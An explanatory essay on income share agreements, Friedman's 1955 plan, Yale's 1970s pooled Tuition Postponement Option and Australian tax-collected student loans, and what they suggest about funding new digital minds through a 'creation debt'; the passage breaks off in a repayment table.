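# Income share agreements and equity in human capital as models for financing new digital minds

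## Loans, shares of income, and paying for one's own creation

An income share agreement, or ISA, is a contract under which a funder pays for someone's education or training and the recipient then pays the funder a fixed percentage of their income for a set period. Colleges, coding schools and private investors in the United States have offered ISAs as an alternative to student loans. The economist Milton Friedman proposed the modern idea in 1955. A few writers have since applied it to digital minds that do not exist yet, suggesting that the maker of such a mind could recover the cost of creating it from its later earnings. That proposal takes most of its features from student finance.

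Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn. Like a machine, human capital costs money before it yields any. Ritter and Webber (2019), in *Modern Income-Share Agreements in Postsecondary Education*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, point out that a lender can repossess a car or a house but not a degree, and that a young student's future pay is very uncertain. Private lenders are therefore likely to lend too little for education.

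A firm that needs money can borrow it or sell shares. Borrowing creates debt, a fixed sum that the firm owes however badly the business does. Selling shares creates equity, a claim on a fraction of the profits, which may be large, small or zero. Equity in human capital is a similar claim on a fraction of a person's earnings. An ordinary student loan is debt, while an income share agreement (ISA) is much closer to equity, though it lasts for a limited time and usually has a cap on payments. American regulators have nevertheless come to treat ISAs as loans.

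### The four terms of an ISA

What a recipient pays depends on four terms:

- The percentage is the share of income that goes to the funder.
- The length is the number of months or years for which payments last.
- The income threshold is the income below which nothing is due.
- The payment cap is the total after which the obligation ends, whatever the person earns.

Zaber, Steiner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Income Share Agreements*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that no single contract term gives the price of an ISA, because a high percentage often comes with a short length. In the public documents of 160 American institutions, they found percentages from 1.4 to 30 (most often 10), income thresholds from $12,000 to $100,000 (most often $40,000) and lengths from 14 months to ten years (just under four years on average). Payment caps ran as high as two and a half times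 the amount funded. For roughly 40 percent of the contracts, the public documents left out the percentage, the threshold or the length, so a prospective student could not have used them to work out a monthly payment.

Most ISAs that Ritter and Webber knew of charged the percentage on all income once a person passed the threshold, not only on the part above it, so a small raise could leave someone worse off. In many contracts, time spent unemployed does not count towards the required number of payments, so the obligation can continue, up to a longer time limit. This makes the ISA safer for the funder but gives the student less protection.

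Leaving an ISA early is expensive too. Pacific Lutheran University (2020) told students they could end their ISA at any time by paying the cap minus what they had already paid. It also told them that their payments were not tied to the value of the tuition credit they had received.

### One student, three possible incomes

Suppose training costs $20,000. With a ten-year loan at 7 percent interest, every graduate pays about $2,848 a year, or roughly $28,500 in all. With an ISA, graduates pay 6 percent of their income for ten years, with an income threshold of $30,000 and a payment cap of $40,000. For simplicity, each graduate's income stays constant, and years below the threshold count towards the ten.

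A graduate who earns $25,000 pays nothing under the ISA, while the loan would take more than 11 percent of their income. One who earns $50,000 pays $3,000 a year and $30,000 in all, slightly more than the loan costs. One who earns $120,000 pays $7,200 a year and reaches the cap in year six, but would pay $72,000 without it.

An income-contingent loan, which is easy to confuse with an ISA, has a stated balance and instalments that depend on income. If the same $20,000 carries 7 percent interest, and the borrower pays 6 percent of income in any year when their income exceeds $30,000, the monthly payments look like those of the ISA, but the total paid is very different.

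| Yearly income | Fixed loan, total paid | ISA, total paid | Same ISA without a cap | Income-contingent loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | about $28,500 | $0 | $0 | $0 after ten years, with about $39,300 still owing |
| $50,000 | about $28,500 | $30,000 | $30,000 | about $27,900 |
| $120,000 | about $28,500 | $40,000 | $72,000 | about $23,000 |

Under the income-contingent loan, the graduate on $120,000 pays less in total than the graduate on $50,000, because larger instalments clear the balance sooner and interest has less time to build up. The worst-paid graduate, on $25,000, gets relief from instalments, but the balance nearly doubles and remains owed unless the lender eventually writes it off. An ISA has no balance, so the same graduate owes nothing after the ten years.

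This is why economists describe an ISA as insurance. Before training, students don't know which row of the table they will end up in. The ISA protects them if they earn $25,000, and they pay for that protection if they end up in either of the other two rows. On these numbers, the ISA costs more than the loan for anyone who earns above about $47,500. The graduate earning $120,000 pays $11,500 more than a borrower would, and in effect pays interest of about 26 percent a year. Zaber and colleagues accept that a small overpayment could count as the price of the insurance, but they still class overpayment as a risk, because students cannot know when they sign how large it will be or whether the protection is worth it.

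In the table, a funder who trains one student of each kind spends $60,000 and collects $70,000 over the ten years, a return of a little under 4 percent a year. Without the cap, the return would rise to about 11 percent, and all the extra money would come from the graduate earning $120,000. Well-paid graduates therefore insure badly paid ones, and the cap limits how much. Ritter and Webber consider a cap necessary because students with good prospects would otherwise have little reason to sign.

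### Who signs, and what they do afterwards

So far the example has assumed that students know equally little about their future pay. Adverse selection is the tendency of people who privately expect low earnings to be the keenest to sell a share of them. Suppose the student bound for $120,000 roughly expects that income. She would repay $40,000 under the share agreement but $28,500 on the loan, so she takes the loan. The funder has now spent $40,000 on the other two students and will get back $30,000. To recover its outlay without interest, it has to raise the percentage from 6 to 8. At 8 percent the graduate on $50,000 pays $40,000, so a student who foresees that income would also rather borrow, leaving only the student heading for $25,000, who pays nothing at any percentage.

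Real students know less than this, and many would accept a somewhat bad deal for the protection. In *Opportunity Unraveled*, Herbst and Hendren (2024) estimated how much students know, using a national survey of more than 20,000 first-year American college students that recorded their expected earnings and occupations in 2012 and their actual outcomes five years later. They estimate that students already knew about half of the eventual variation in their incomes when they enrolled, even after accounting for what a funder could observe. A typical student would have to pay back $1.64 in present value for every dollar of funding to cover the cost of those who would sign because they expected to earn little. Given how risk-averse they assume students are, hardly anyone values the insurance that highly, so private funders cannot break even.

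The contracts that colleges have actually sold offer a little evidence on the other side. Ritter and Webber heard from colleges that students with ISAs looked much like other students, but they called the evidence slim and mixed, and warned that a problem absent from a small market could still appear in a large one. I think the survey estimate is stronger evidence, though it describes hypothetical contracts.

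Moral hazard is the tendency to earn less, or report less, because part of the earnings goes to someone else. A graduate on $29,500 who accepts a raise to $31,000 crosses the threshold, owes $1,860 and ends the year $360 poorer. A graduate on $50,000 keeps only 94 cents of each extra dollar, before tax, and may decide that overtime is not worth it. The fixed loan has no such effect, because the graduate owes $2,848 regardless of earnings. Herbst and Hendren argue that moral hazard cannot destroy a market by itself. Someone who has sold a very small share of their income will hardly change how they work, so the funder loses little. But even a very small share attracts the people who expect to earn least.

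### Minds that begin by owing

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and has interests that matter morally. It might be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is a working computer simulation of a biological brain. Writers disagree about what a system needs in order to have such interests. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. Other philosophers think that preferences, goals or agency could be enough without experience, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) bases its argument on systems that are assumed to feel nothing. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the dispute by using observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn.

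Shiller calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now, and whether any present system qualifies is disputed. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, denies that AI systems feel or experience anything, and criticises the AI company Anthropic for writing that it is unsure whether the interests of its model Claude count morally. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built. The 67 experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 were more open to the prospect. Their median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050, although the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. The ethics of funding such minds can be worked out without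 settling who is right about today's systems, because someone might one day make a digital mind and want to be paid for it.

The creator is the person or firm that pays to bring a new mind into existence. Most of the surveyed experts expected companies to lead production in the first decade, and a company will usually want its money back. In *How to Pay to Exist*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes the problem that the creator has to pay up front, while any value the new creature produces comes later. His possible solutions include a creature "in debt for its creation costs" and one in whose income other people own shares. A creation debt is a new mind's obligation, from its first moment, to repay what it cost to make. The mind might owe a fixed sum, as a borrower does, or a percentage of its income, as a student with an ISA does.

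Suppose the $20,000 pays for making a digital mind instead of training a student, and the law lets the mind earn and keep money. The creator takes 6 percent of its income for ten years, with the same threshold and cap. The figures in the ISA column of the table don't change. A mind that finds only low-paid work owes nothing, and one that earns very well stops paying in year six. Purely as a schedule of payments, this is no harsher than what colleges have offered eighteen-year-olds.

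A student exists before she signs an income share agreement, so she can compare it with a loan, or turn both down and carry on with her life. A new mind financed this way cannot do either, and it has no earlier life against which to measure what it gained. But it receives its existence, which is much more than a course of training, and perhaps nobody would have paid to create it without some prospect of repayment.

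The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an owner who builds a robot with human-like intelligence and feelings for $1,000. The owner tires of paying $10 a month to run it and proposes to switch it off, arguing that it owes its existence to the owner. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with parents who painlessly kill a nine-year-old to save money for a boat. A child may in some sense owe its existence to its parents, they reply, but "that is not a callable debt". In their view, the obligation falls mainly on the creator, who must at least give such a being a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

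Their argument is aimed at creators who would end or subjugate a life, and taking 6 percent of income above a threshold, up to a cap, is a far milder demand. It may be compatible with the fair chance they insist on, or it may be a milder form of the same mistake. Even if a student may fairly sell a share of future income to get training, it remains an open question whether a creator may fairly make a mind that already owes one.

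## Friedman's 1955 plan to buy a share of a student's earnings

*The Role of Government in Education* (Friedman, 1955) is best known for proposing vouchers that parents could spend at a school of their choice. Its later section on vocational and professional training introduces the idea of buying a share of a student's earnings. Friedman argued that taxpayers should help pay for basic schooling because everyone benefits when citizens can read and hold some values in common, as a democracy requires, and because the particular neighbours who gain can't be identified and charged. Training as a dentist or a vet mostly raises the trainee's own pay, so he wanted trainees to pay for it themselves, but he thought many could not raise the money.

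### The evidence from the 1930s

His evidence came from earlier work with the economist Simon Kuznets. *Incomes in the Professions and in Other Pursuits* (Friedman and Kuznets, 1954), a chapter of a book first published in 1945, compared American professionals with all other workers, relying mainly on income estimates for 1935 and 1936. Professionals earned two to three times as much. To see whether training costs could explain this, Friedman and Kuznets estimated how much more a professional would have to earn to break even. They assumed seven years of training, at $500 a year for fees, books and equipment, and an alternative job as an unskilled labourer at about $750 a year. On those assumptions, a professional needed to earn at most 70 percent more, and almost half of that made up for starting to earn later. If the alternative was skilled work at $1,430 a year, 55 percent was enough.

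In 1955 Friedman concluded that Americans were investing too little in training. He reasoned that if investors could fund training as easily as machines, high professional incomes would attract more trainees, and the added competition would push those incomes down until they only just repaid the cost of training. Incomes had not fallen that far, so he inferred that something was keeping investment out.

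The figures are less certain than they appear in the 1955 essay. Friedman and Kuznets called the 70 percent a guess. Professionals tended to live in larger cities, where incomes were generally higher. After a rough correction for this, they earned 85 to 180 percent more than other workers, and the bottom of that range is not far above 70 percent. Still, the 70 percent was an upper estimate, and the only comparable study Friedman and Kuznets knew of, by J. R. Walsh, also found that training beyond high school returned more than it cost.

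A shortage of money may not explain the whole gap. Professional work required ability, although the two economists doubted that ability could explain most of it. They also thought that a professional's child was more likely to know about openings and have useful contacts than the child of an unskilled labourer who earned as much. They called their conclusion tentative. Funding every student would remove only one of these obstacles, so some of the gap might well remain.

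### The trouble with fixed loans

The first problem is that the lender has no security, as Ritter and Webber also describe. A lender cannot repossess a degree and, as Friedman put it, nobody can buy or sell the graduate in a "non-slave state". The economist Alfred Marshall, whom Friedman and Kuznets quote, had similarly written that a worker sells his work but "he himself remains his own property". Whoever paid to raise and educate him sees very little of his later wages. Collecting from graduates is also expensive because they move around.

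The second problem is risk. Professional incomes vary widely with ability, energy and luck, so many borrowers would never repay a fixed loan. The lender has to recover those losses from the other borrowers. If a quarter of borrowers repay nothing, a lender who wants to earn 5 percent on ten-year loans must charge about 11.4 percent. Friedman thought that such rates would break the usury laws, which limit the interest a lender may charge, and would put borrowers off even if they were legal. The most reluctant would be those who had other assets, or expected to have them, because they were the ones who might have to sell something to pay.

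Another problem with a loan is that the lender can lose everything but can never gain more than the interest. Friedman therefore proposed equity, as in a risky company. The investor would pay for someone's training and "buy" a share in their earning prospects, so gains on some students could offset losses on others.

Friedman acknowledged a counterexample in Sweden, where he had heard that fixed loans at moderate interest rates were a very common way to pay for university. He suggested that Swedish graduates' incomes might vary less, but he did not think this fully explained it and asked for more research. If Swedish lenders managed without shares of income, the case against fixed loans may depend more on how unequal graduates' pay is, and on who bears the losses, than on anything special about human capital.

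The idea was about ten years old by then. In a footnote to the earlier book, Friedman and Kuznets had described a person selling "stock" in himself, and had conceded that the analogy might seem fantastic at first. Barr (2016), in *Milton Friedman and the finance of higher education*, treats that footnote as a brief mention and the 1955 essay as the first worked-out proposal for repayments that depend on income. That description fits equity, but also the public loans that Australia and England later collected through their tax systems. Schwartz (2015), in *The Corporatization of Personhood*, likewise traces income-contingent loans back to Friedman. Payments on those loans also depend on income, but the borrower has a balance to repay, which Friedman's plan did not include.

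### Why nobody was already selling such contracts

Friedman's first explanation for why private investors had not pursued these seemingly high returns was the cost of running the business. An investor would have to keep track of people as they moved and get accurate statements of their income for decades. This would be especially expensive for a small investor with clients scattered across the country.

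Friedman suspected that prejudice had also played a large part. The idea was new, and people disliked comparing an investment in a person with an investment in a machine. He expected them to condemn the contracts irrationally, even when both sides had agreed to them freely. He thought life insurance companies were the best-suited investors, but law and custom restricted what they could invest in.

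Friedman nonetheless believed that early entrants could make enough to justify very heavy administrative costs, partly because they could pick the most promising students. In a footnote, he imagined an insurance company whose name, as the funder of a doctor's or lawyer's training, would attract customers to that professional, like a seal of approval on a household product. Selecting students this carefully is profitable for the investor but leaves less promising students without funding.

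### The government version

Friedman would have preferred private firms, foundations or universities to do the investing. Since they had not, he thought the federal government could. He rejected subsidies, the usual form of help, because students who paid none of the cost would train even when their extra earnings did not cover it. Officials would then have to ration places, and the students who got them would keep the whole gain while taxpayers paid for the training.

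Friedman proposed that the government advance a limited sum each year to anyone who met minimum quality standards and spent the money at a recognised institution. For every $1,000 advanced, the recipient would owe x percent of earnings above y dollars "in each future year". The tax authorities could collect the payment along with income tax. He wanted y set at the average or most common earnings of people without the training, and x set so that the scheme paid for itself.

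He gave no figures for x or y, but it is easy to work through an example. Suppose that trained people earn on average $10,000 a year above y, counting anyone below y as zero, and that they work for 40 years. Suppose also that the government wants a return of 5 percent. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so $1 a year for 40 years is worth about $17.16 now:

(1 − 1.05⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 17.16

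Earnings of $10,000 a year above y are therefore worth about $171,600 today. To get back $1,000, the government needs this fraction of them:

x = $1,000 ÷ $171,600 ≈ 0.58 percent

A student who takes $20,000 owes twenty times as much, or about 11.7 percent of everything earned above y. Three such students, whose earnings above y average $10,000, might fare like this:

| Yearly earnings above y | Yearly payment | Value today of 40 years of payments |
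|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5,000 | about $583 | $10,000 |
| $25,000 | about $2,914 | $50,000 |

The three students received $60,000 between them, and their payments have a present value of $60,000. The best-paid student's payments account for $50,000 of that and total about $117,000 over a career.

Under Friedman's plan, payments last for a whole working life and have no cap, whereas the contracts that American colleges later sold lasted a few years and capped payments. His plan also handles small raises better. The percentage applies only to income above the threshold, so a small raise can never leave a graduate worse off, as it can under most modern income share agreements.

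This approach has its own weakness, because the government charges for earnings above y, which are not quite the same as the gain from training. Someone who would have earned well above y anyway pays for talent or family advantages that the government did not create, while a person pays nothing if training raises their earnings from far below y to just under it.

The result also depends on guesses about the distant future. If average earnings above y are $8,000, x has to be about 0.73 percent. If the government needs a return of 7 percent instead of 5, x rises to 0.75 percent, and the student who received $20,000 owes 15 percent of earnings above y. Friedman knew that data on current earnings would give only a rough approximation. He worried more that x and y would become "political footballs" and the scheme a disguised subsidy. In the example, if a legislature rounded x down to 0.5 percent,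 the government would recover only about 86 cents on the dollar, and it might be many years before anyone could be sure of the loss.

He also foresaw that very successful graduates might emigrate to avoid paying, although he noted that income tax already gave them a much stronger reason to leave. He weighed these difficulties against a large social gain. Expensive training was open mainly to people whose parents or benefactors could pay, which protected them from competition and passed inequality down the generations. Wider access to capital would reduce inequality without the redistribution he disliked.

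### A charge on money but not on pleasure

Friedman himself raised the objection that a job gives people things other than money, such as interesting work, and the government can take a percentage only of the money. His example was a doctor who could go into research or private practice. He supposed that most doctors would choose research if the pay were equal, so private practice has to pay more to attract them.

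Suppose private practice pays $10,000 a year more than research, and a doctor values the pleasures of research at $9,500 a year. Without the plan, she goes into practice. If she owes 11.7 percent of her earnings above y, she keeps only about $8,830 of the extra $10,000, so research becomes the better choice. The government then loses about $1,170 a year. If enough doctors do the same, it has to raise x to break even, which makes research even more attractive. Friedman concluded that the plan would draw too many people into the more pleasant uses of their training and would still leave investment in training somewhat too low.

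This is a form of moral hazard. Friedman thought fixed loans might reduce the problem but would not eliminate it, since doctors in pleasant, badly paid jobs would default more often. He treated this as a qualification to his plan, which seems right on these numbers. The problem would be harder to dismiss at much higher percentages.

### What he left out about who would sign

Friedman comes closest to addressing adverse selection in a remark about insurance. Ideally, he wrote, x and y should differ between people whenever someone can predict differences in their earnings, just as life insurers charge different premiums to groups with different life expectancies. This deals with differences that the funder can see, so a medical student could get a lower x than a music student. The essay offers no remedy for differences that only the students know about.

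Friedman did not ask whether a share of income would deter the students who expected to earn the most. This is a little surprising, because he saw that high interest rates on loans would deter the borrowers most likely to have to pay them. In his terms, income depends on ability, energy and good fortune. Nobody can foresee good fortune, but students may have a fair idea of how hard they intend to work.

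His plan could then unravel in the same way as an ordinary income share agreement. If the student on course to earn $25,000 above y pays for training with family money instead, the government must raise its share from 11.7 to about 46.6 percent to recover what it advanced to the other two. The student on course to earn $5,000 above y then has a strong reason to leave as well.

Adverse selection would explain the missing private market differently from Friedman's essay. A tax office could reduce high running costs, and prejudice could fade with time, but adverse selection would remain even under a government scheme if students could choose whether to join and the scheme had to pay for itself, as Friedman wanted. If Herbst and Hendren's later estimate is right, private investors may have had good reason to stay away. Purdue University's income share agreements later provided some direct evidence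 about who signs.

### "Partial slavery"

Friedman considered these contracts economically equivalent to buying a share in someone's earning capacity, and so to "partial slavery", but he saw no legal obstacle to them. The phrase is a fair enough description of the money, since a slaveholder takes everything a person earns beyond their keep and the investor takes a fraction. Schwartz agrees that in this narrow sense the difference is one of degree. He adds that, without regulation, nothing would stop people from selling larger and larger shares of themselves and giving investors more say over what they do. Oei and Ring (2014), in *The New “Human Equity” Transactions*, analyze the contracts using the test that tax lawyers use to tell lenders from owners, and say that using it means we must consider whether investors hold "ownership interests in human persons".

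The comparison leaves out control over work. In Allen, Chen and Naidu's (2025) economic model of American slavery in 1860, slaveholders took the proceeds of other people's work, forced them to work more, and assigned them to whichever jobs made the owner the most money. Under Friedman's plan, the graduate decides how much to work and at what. His own objection about the doctor who prefers research depends on this freedom, because an owner would have sent her into private practice.

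Schwartz tests the remark against the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States. The Supreme Court has read involuntary servitude as labour compelled by physical coercion or by force of law. A person who sells a share of their income has to hand over part of what they earn, but usually doesn't have to earn anything. Schwartz argues that even a contract requiring work would not be involuntary servitude, because no threat would have made the person sign it and breaking it would not be a crime.

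The closest precedent he discusses is *Bailey v. Alabama*, from 1911. A worker named Bailey took a $15 advance and promised a year's labour at $12 a month, from which his employer would keep $1.25 a month to recover the money. Alabama convicted him of a crime for breaking the contract and sentenced him to hard labour. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the law behind it. According to Schwartz, the Court objected only to punishing a worker for quitting, not to trading an advance for part of later wages. He concludes that income shares are constitutional as long as breach remains a civil matter.

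Both defences rely on the student's consent. Friedman starts from a society based on voluntary exchange, and says that his belief in freedom applies to "responsible" individuals, a group that excludes children. He treats parents as responsible for their children, but admits that this rests largely on expediency. He defends income shares as a bargain that adults should be free to make. A creation debt binds a new mind before it can agree to anything, so it would need a different justification.

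Friedman's other remark about slavery comes in his discussion of security for loans. He argued that even if a lender could seize a graduate, the graduate would be poor security, because a person's output, unlike a building's, depends on their cooperation. He added that slavery is economically inefficient for the same reason, "all ethical considerations aside". Economic historians have since studied that claim extensively, and his reason for it has not held up well.

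Fogel and Engerman (1974), in *Time on the Cross*, calculated that slave agriculture in the American South was 35 percent more efficient than family farming in the North. Historians and economists raised many objections, according to the economics website Econlib. But later work that finds slavery inefficient does not attribute the loss to low farm productivity. Hornbeck and Logan (2023), in *One Giant Leap*, include the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people. They find that emancipation lowered output but lowered those costs far more, for a net gain equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent rise in American productivity. Allen and colleagues estimate that emancipation raised total output by 9.1 percent. In their model, farm productivity fell, and the gain came from formerly enslaved people moving into manufacturing and services and to the North.

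On this evidence, slaveholders could get a great deal of work out of people who had every reason not to cooperate, and those people bore most of the waste. So the need for workers' cooperation protects them less than Friedman's aside implies. It might protect a digital mind even less, if its creator could design it to want to work. A creator that legally owned such a mind would have the security that student lenders lack, so it would not need an income share. Friedman's plan becomes relevant only once the law lets the mind keep its own earnings.

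## Yale's pooled repayment plan of the 1970s

Friedman expected investors or the government to bear the loss if graduates earned less than forecast. Yale University tried a version of his idea in 1971 but placed most of that risk on the students. Under its Tuition Postponement Option, borrowers who started repaying in the same year each paid a share of their income until the group had cleared its whole debt. A graduate could repay their own loan in full and still owe money because classmates had not repaid theirs.

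Yale was short of money. A year there cost undergraduates $4,400, up $500 from the year before, according to TIME's *Education*, and the university had frozen its scholarship funds. Yale University's *The Yale Tuition Postponement Seminar* (1972), the transcript of a meeting for other colleges, records five years of growing deficits. The Ford Foundation had tried to organise a joint experiment among 22 institutions, but they could not get their plans ready in time. Yale went ahead anyway, with the economist James Tobin as its senior adviser, and let any student apply. Duke University started a much smaller plan, which admitted under 2 percent of Duke's students and gave priority to those in fields likely to lead to a good income, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Tuition Deferral*.

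### What members owed

For each $1,000 postponed, a member owed 0.4 percent of adjusted gross income each year for up to 35 years. A member who had postponed $5,000 and earned $20,000 a year therefore paid 2 percent, or $400 annually. A member with no income still owed $29 a year per $1,000, enough to repay the principal over 35 years without interest. Yale's lawyers wanted an unconditional duty to repay the principal, because without one the tax authorities might not have let members deduct the rest of their payments as interest.

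The plan also capped each member's total payments. A member could leave by paying 150 percent of the sum borrowed, plus interest on that larger amount, minus earlier payments. Yale automatically released anyone whose regular payments reached the same total.

Yale borrowed the money from Chemical Bank at short-term rates and passed the interest on to each group of borrowers, along with an administrative charge. It expected each group to finish repaying in 26 or 27 years, assuming that interest rates would exceed the growth of members' incomes by three percentage points. If a group still owed money after 35 years, Yale would bear the loss.

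For the individual, the plan looked much like an income share agreement with a minimum payment and a cap. But the group as a whole had an ordinary loan, and its balance grew whenever payments fell short of the interest. Yale expected payments to fall short for roughly the first twelve years, while members were young and earning little.

### A pool of ten

Suppose ten graduates postpone $5,000 each, so the group owes $50,000. Nine of them each earn $13,000 a year and pay $260, and the tenth earns $20,000 and pays $400. For simplicity, incomes never rise and interest is 3 percent. These assumptions give almost the same repayment timing as Yale's forecast, because the timing depends on the gap between interest and income growth.

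If everyone pays, the group clears its debt in just under 27 years. If two of the $13,000 earners stop paying after ten years, the others have to make up the difference because the group's debt stays the same. The high earner reaches the 150 percent ceiling in year 28 and leaves. The remaining seven pay for more than 33 years.

| What happens | How long the remaining $13,000 earners pay |
|---|---|
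| Everyone pays | 26.8 years |
| Two stop paying after ten years | 33.4 years |
| Two stop, and the high earner buys out after ten years | 33.4 years |
| Two stop, and the high earner leaves after ten years by clearing only their own debt | 35 years, with Yale bearing the remaining loss |

In present value, each of the seven now repays about $5,440 for the $5,000 they borrowed. Without the defaults, each would have repaid about $4,740, less than they borrowed, because the high earner was subsidising them.

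In the third row, the high earner buys out with a cheque for about $5,490, on top of the $4,000 already paid. The other seven finish no later than before, because the buyout costs $7,500 in present value, the most Yale could ever have collected from that person. David Storrs, who ran research for the plan, gave the seminar the same reason for Yale not minding when a high earner bought out.

By the plan's own arithmetic, members who bought out did the others no harm and could even help them, since some of those who left would otherwise have paid less than the ceiling. This complicates a common account of what went wrong, reported in the Yale Daily News, that wealthier members bought out early and left a greater burden on fewer, poorer people. The ceiling itself limited how much rich members helped the others. Without it, the seven members in the example would finish about a year sooner.

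Another way of leaving the plan was more dangerous to the pool. Until shortly before graduation, a student could leave by repaying the loan with interest and a small insurance charge, without the extra 50 percent. A student with a well-paid job waiting could therefore use the plan as a short-term loan. Albert Buesking, the Yale official who chaired the seminar, expected the plan to work unless the students who were going to do well left and the rest stayed.

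### Who joined

More than 1,400 students had signed up by November 1971, including almost a third of freshmen and about a sixth of seniors. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971) put the first semester's lending at $1 million. It also quoted a Harvard financial aid official who thought such a long loan would mortgage students' futures unnecessarily and might reduce alumni giving. By the time Yale stopped lending, about 3,300 people had joined, according to the Yale Daily News.

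Tobin worried about adverse selection from the start, so he advised against offering a fixed loan alongside the plan. The first results reassured Yale, since future lawyers and doctors were joining as well as arts students. But the consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates, in *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option*, later described a fair amount of adverse selection.

Both accounts may be right. Students know whether they plan to be corporate lawyers or legal aid lawyers, but a university can learn little about this from their subject. Neither account has figures on what members expected to earn, which is one reason Purdue's later records are more useful on this point.

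### Collecting the money

Members paid twice a year, based on the income they reported. Yale could ask for their tax returns but planned to check only some. A law professor on the seminar's legal panel warned that if a borrower disappeared to somewhere like California, Yale might prefer to write off a small debt rather than sue.

Yale's forecast assumed that 1 percent of members would default. Storrs calculated that a 5 percent default rate would add only about a year and a half to the repayment period, so he did not consider defaults critical. *The Yale Tuition Postponement Plan in the mid-seventies* (West, 1976) called the high default rate the most dangerous weakness of this kind of loan. According to Higher Education Strategy Associates, Yale also had trouble keeping in touch with graduates and getting them to disclose their incomes.

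Interest rates were a separate danger. The seminar's panel thought a group might need about 36 years to repay its debt if the interest rate exceeded income growth by four percentage points instead of three. Charles Long, Yale's deputy provost, later told the Yale Daily News that inflation, changes in tax law and defaults had all kept the groups in debt.

Members' payments varied widely. By Storrs's figures, someone who made only the minimum payments repaid about $380 in present value for each $1,000 borrowed, while someone who reached the ceiling repaid $1,500. A graduate who bought out after a year paid about 60 percent interest, while one who bought out just before the group finished paid about 10 percent a year. Yale itself was borrowing at 7 percent.

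### How the plan ended

Yale stopped lending under the plan in 1978. Credit Slips' *Precedents for Income-Contingent Lending, at Home and Abroad* (2007) attributes this largely to collection problems and to the unexpectedly high payments required of high earners. Palacios's *Human Capital Contracts* (2002) instead says that subsidised federal loans ended such programmes early. Cheaper loans would also have made adverse selection worse.

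Existing members had to keep paying. Some resented subsidising less successful classmates, some threatened to sue, and many had not expected to pay for so long. In 1999 Yale agreed to release everyone who had paid regularly, with final payments due by the end of 2001, several years before most groups were due to finish. Yale took over the remaining debt and refunded the extra amount members had paid because of a 1986 tax change. The bailout did not cover people who had defaulted.

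The complaint about length is a little odd. The first group began paying in about 1972, so by 1999 even it had only just reached the 26 or 27 years Yale had forecast. Perhaps many borrowers had never taken in the forecast, or could see that their groups would miss it.

### Which faults came from the pool

The length of repayment was uncertain because repayment was pooled. Under Palacios's proposed contract, a student might receive $10,000 and pay 4 percent of income for ten years. If other students default, the investor loses money and may charge the next students more, but this student still finishes after ten years. Yale's members bore the investor's risk but could not choose whom to fund, check anyone's income or sell their stake.

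Pooling also explains much of the resentment. High earners subsidise low earners under any income share agreement that breaks even, but at Yale they subsidised their classmates, including some who could pay and didn't.

The rise in interest rates hurt members because they owed a balance as a group. Under an ordinary income share agreement, it would have hurt whoever supplied the money.

Even without a pool, any funder who takes a share of income has to keep track of people for years, attract some who expect to do well, and decide what counts as income. Yale had particular difficulty with married couples. A member who filed a joint tax return paid on their own income or half the couple's, whichever was higher. A graduate who stayed at home with the children while their spouse earned $20,000 therefore paid on $10,000, although the spouse might never have attended Yale.

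### Was it fair as insurance?

Tobin defended the plan as mutual insurance against a badly paid career. He argued that nobody thinks of people with fire insurance as victims when their houses never burn down, even though they pay for those whose houses do. This is a good answer to a graduate whose only complaint is having to pay more because they earned more than their classmates.

The insurance analogy is a weaker answer to someone who paid longer because classmates refused to pay. Fire insurance doesn't normally cover fires that policyholders set deliberately, and they can usually switch insurers without paying a premium like the 50 percent Yale charged to leave its plan. Tobin warned against pushing the analogy too far and admitted that the plan also redistributed money, especially if future high earners had no other way to borrow and some low earners had chosen their careers partly because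 Yale and the tax office would take so much of any extra pay.

The members had also agreed to the terms, which Yale took some care to explain. Each student signed a disclosure statement with worked examples, and a parent or sponsor also had to sign. Staff spent 20 to 30 minutes explaining the contract, although at busy times they saw students in groups of four or five. Still, some undergraduates did not know what a tax return looked like, and no student could know how many classmates would default or who all the other members would be.

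I think the students' consent justifies the percentage, the ceiling and the 35-year limit, all of which Yale stated plainly. It does less to justify the extra years caused by defaults, because Yale could estimate that risk and pursue the people who didn't pay far better than a 19-year-old could. When Yale absorbed the remaining debt, it took on a cost it probably should have borne from the start.

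A creator could pool the debts of new minds in the same way, making each one responsible for the rest of its batch. Unlike Yale's students, who could leave before graduation, the minds could not leave before their obligation began. The insurance might also be worth less to them. Tobin relied on good and bad luck averaging out across a large group, but a thousand copies of one digital mind, all doing the same work, could lose their incomes at once, leaving no lucky members to pay for the others.

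## Government loans repaid through the tax system in Australia and England

Yale had to track down its graduates and ask what they earned. A government's tax office already does this, and Friedman thought it could collect graduates' payments along with their income tax. Australia began collecting payments this way in 1989, and Britain introduced similar loans in 1998. Payments rise and fall with income in both countries, as Friedman wanted, but graduates stop paying once they have repaid the balance.

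### Australia's scheme

*Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment* (De Silva, 2024) describes Australia's Higher Education Loan Programme (HELP) as the first nationwide income-contingent student loan scheme. Students can pay their share of tuition upfront or borrow it from the government. Employers withhold repayments from wages, and the tax office settles the exact amount after the borrower files a tax return. Bankruptcy does not cancel the debt, which lasts until the borrower repays it or dies.

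The loan carries no interest above inflation. Each June the government raises balances in line with consumer prices or wages, whichever has grown more slowly. The increase in June 2026 was 2.8 percent, according to the employment website FairWorkMate.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) gives the terms for 2026–27, in Australian dollars, in *About minimum compulsory repayment income and rates*:

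| Yearly income | Compulsory repayment |
|---|---|
| Up to $69,528 | Nothing |
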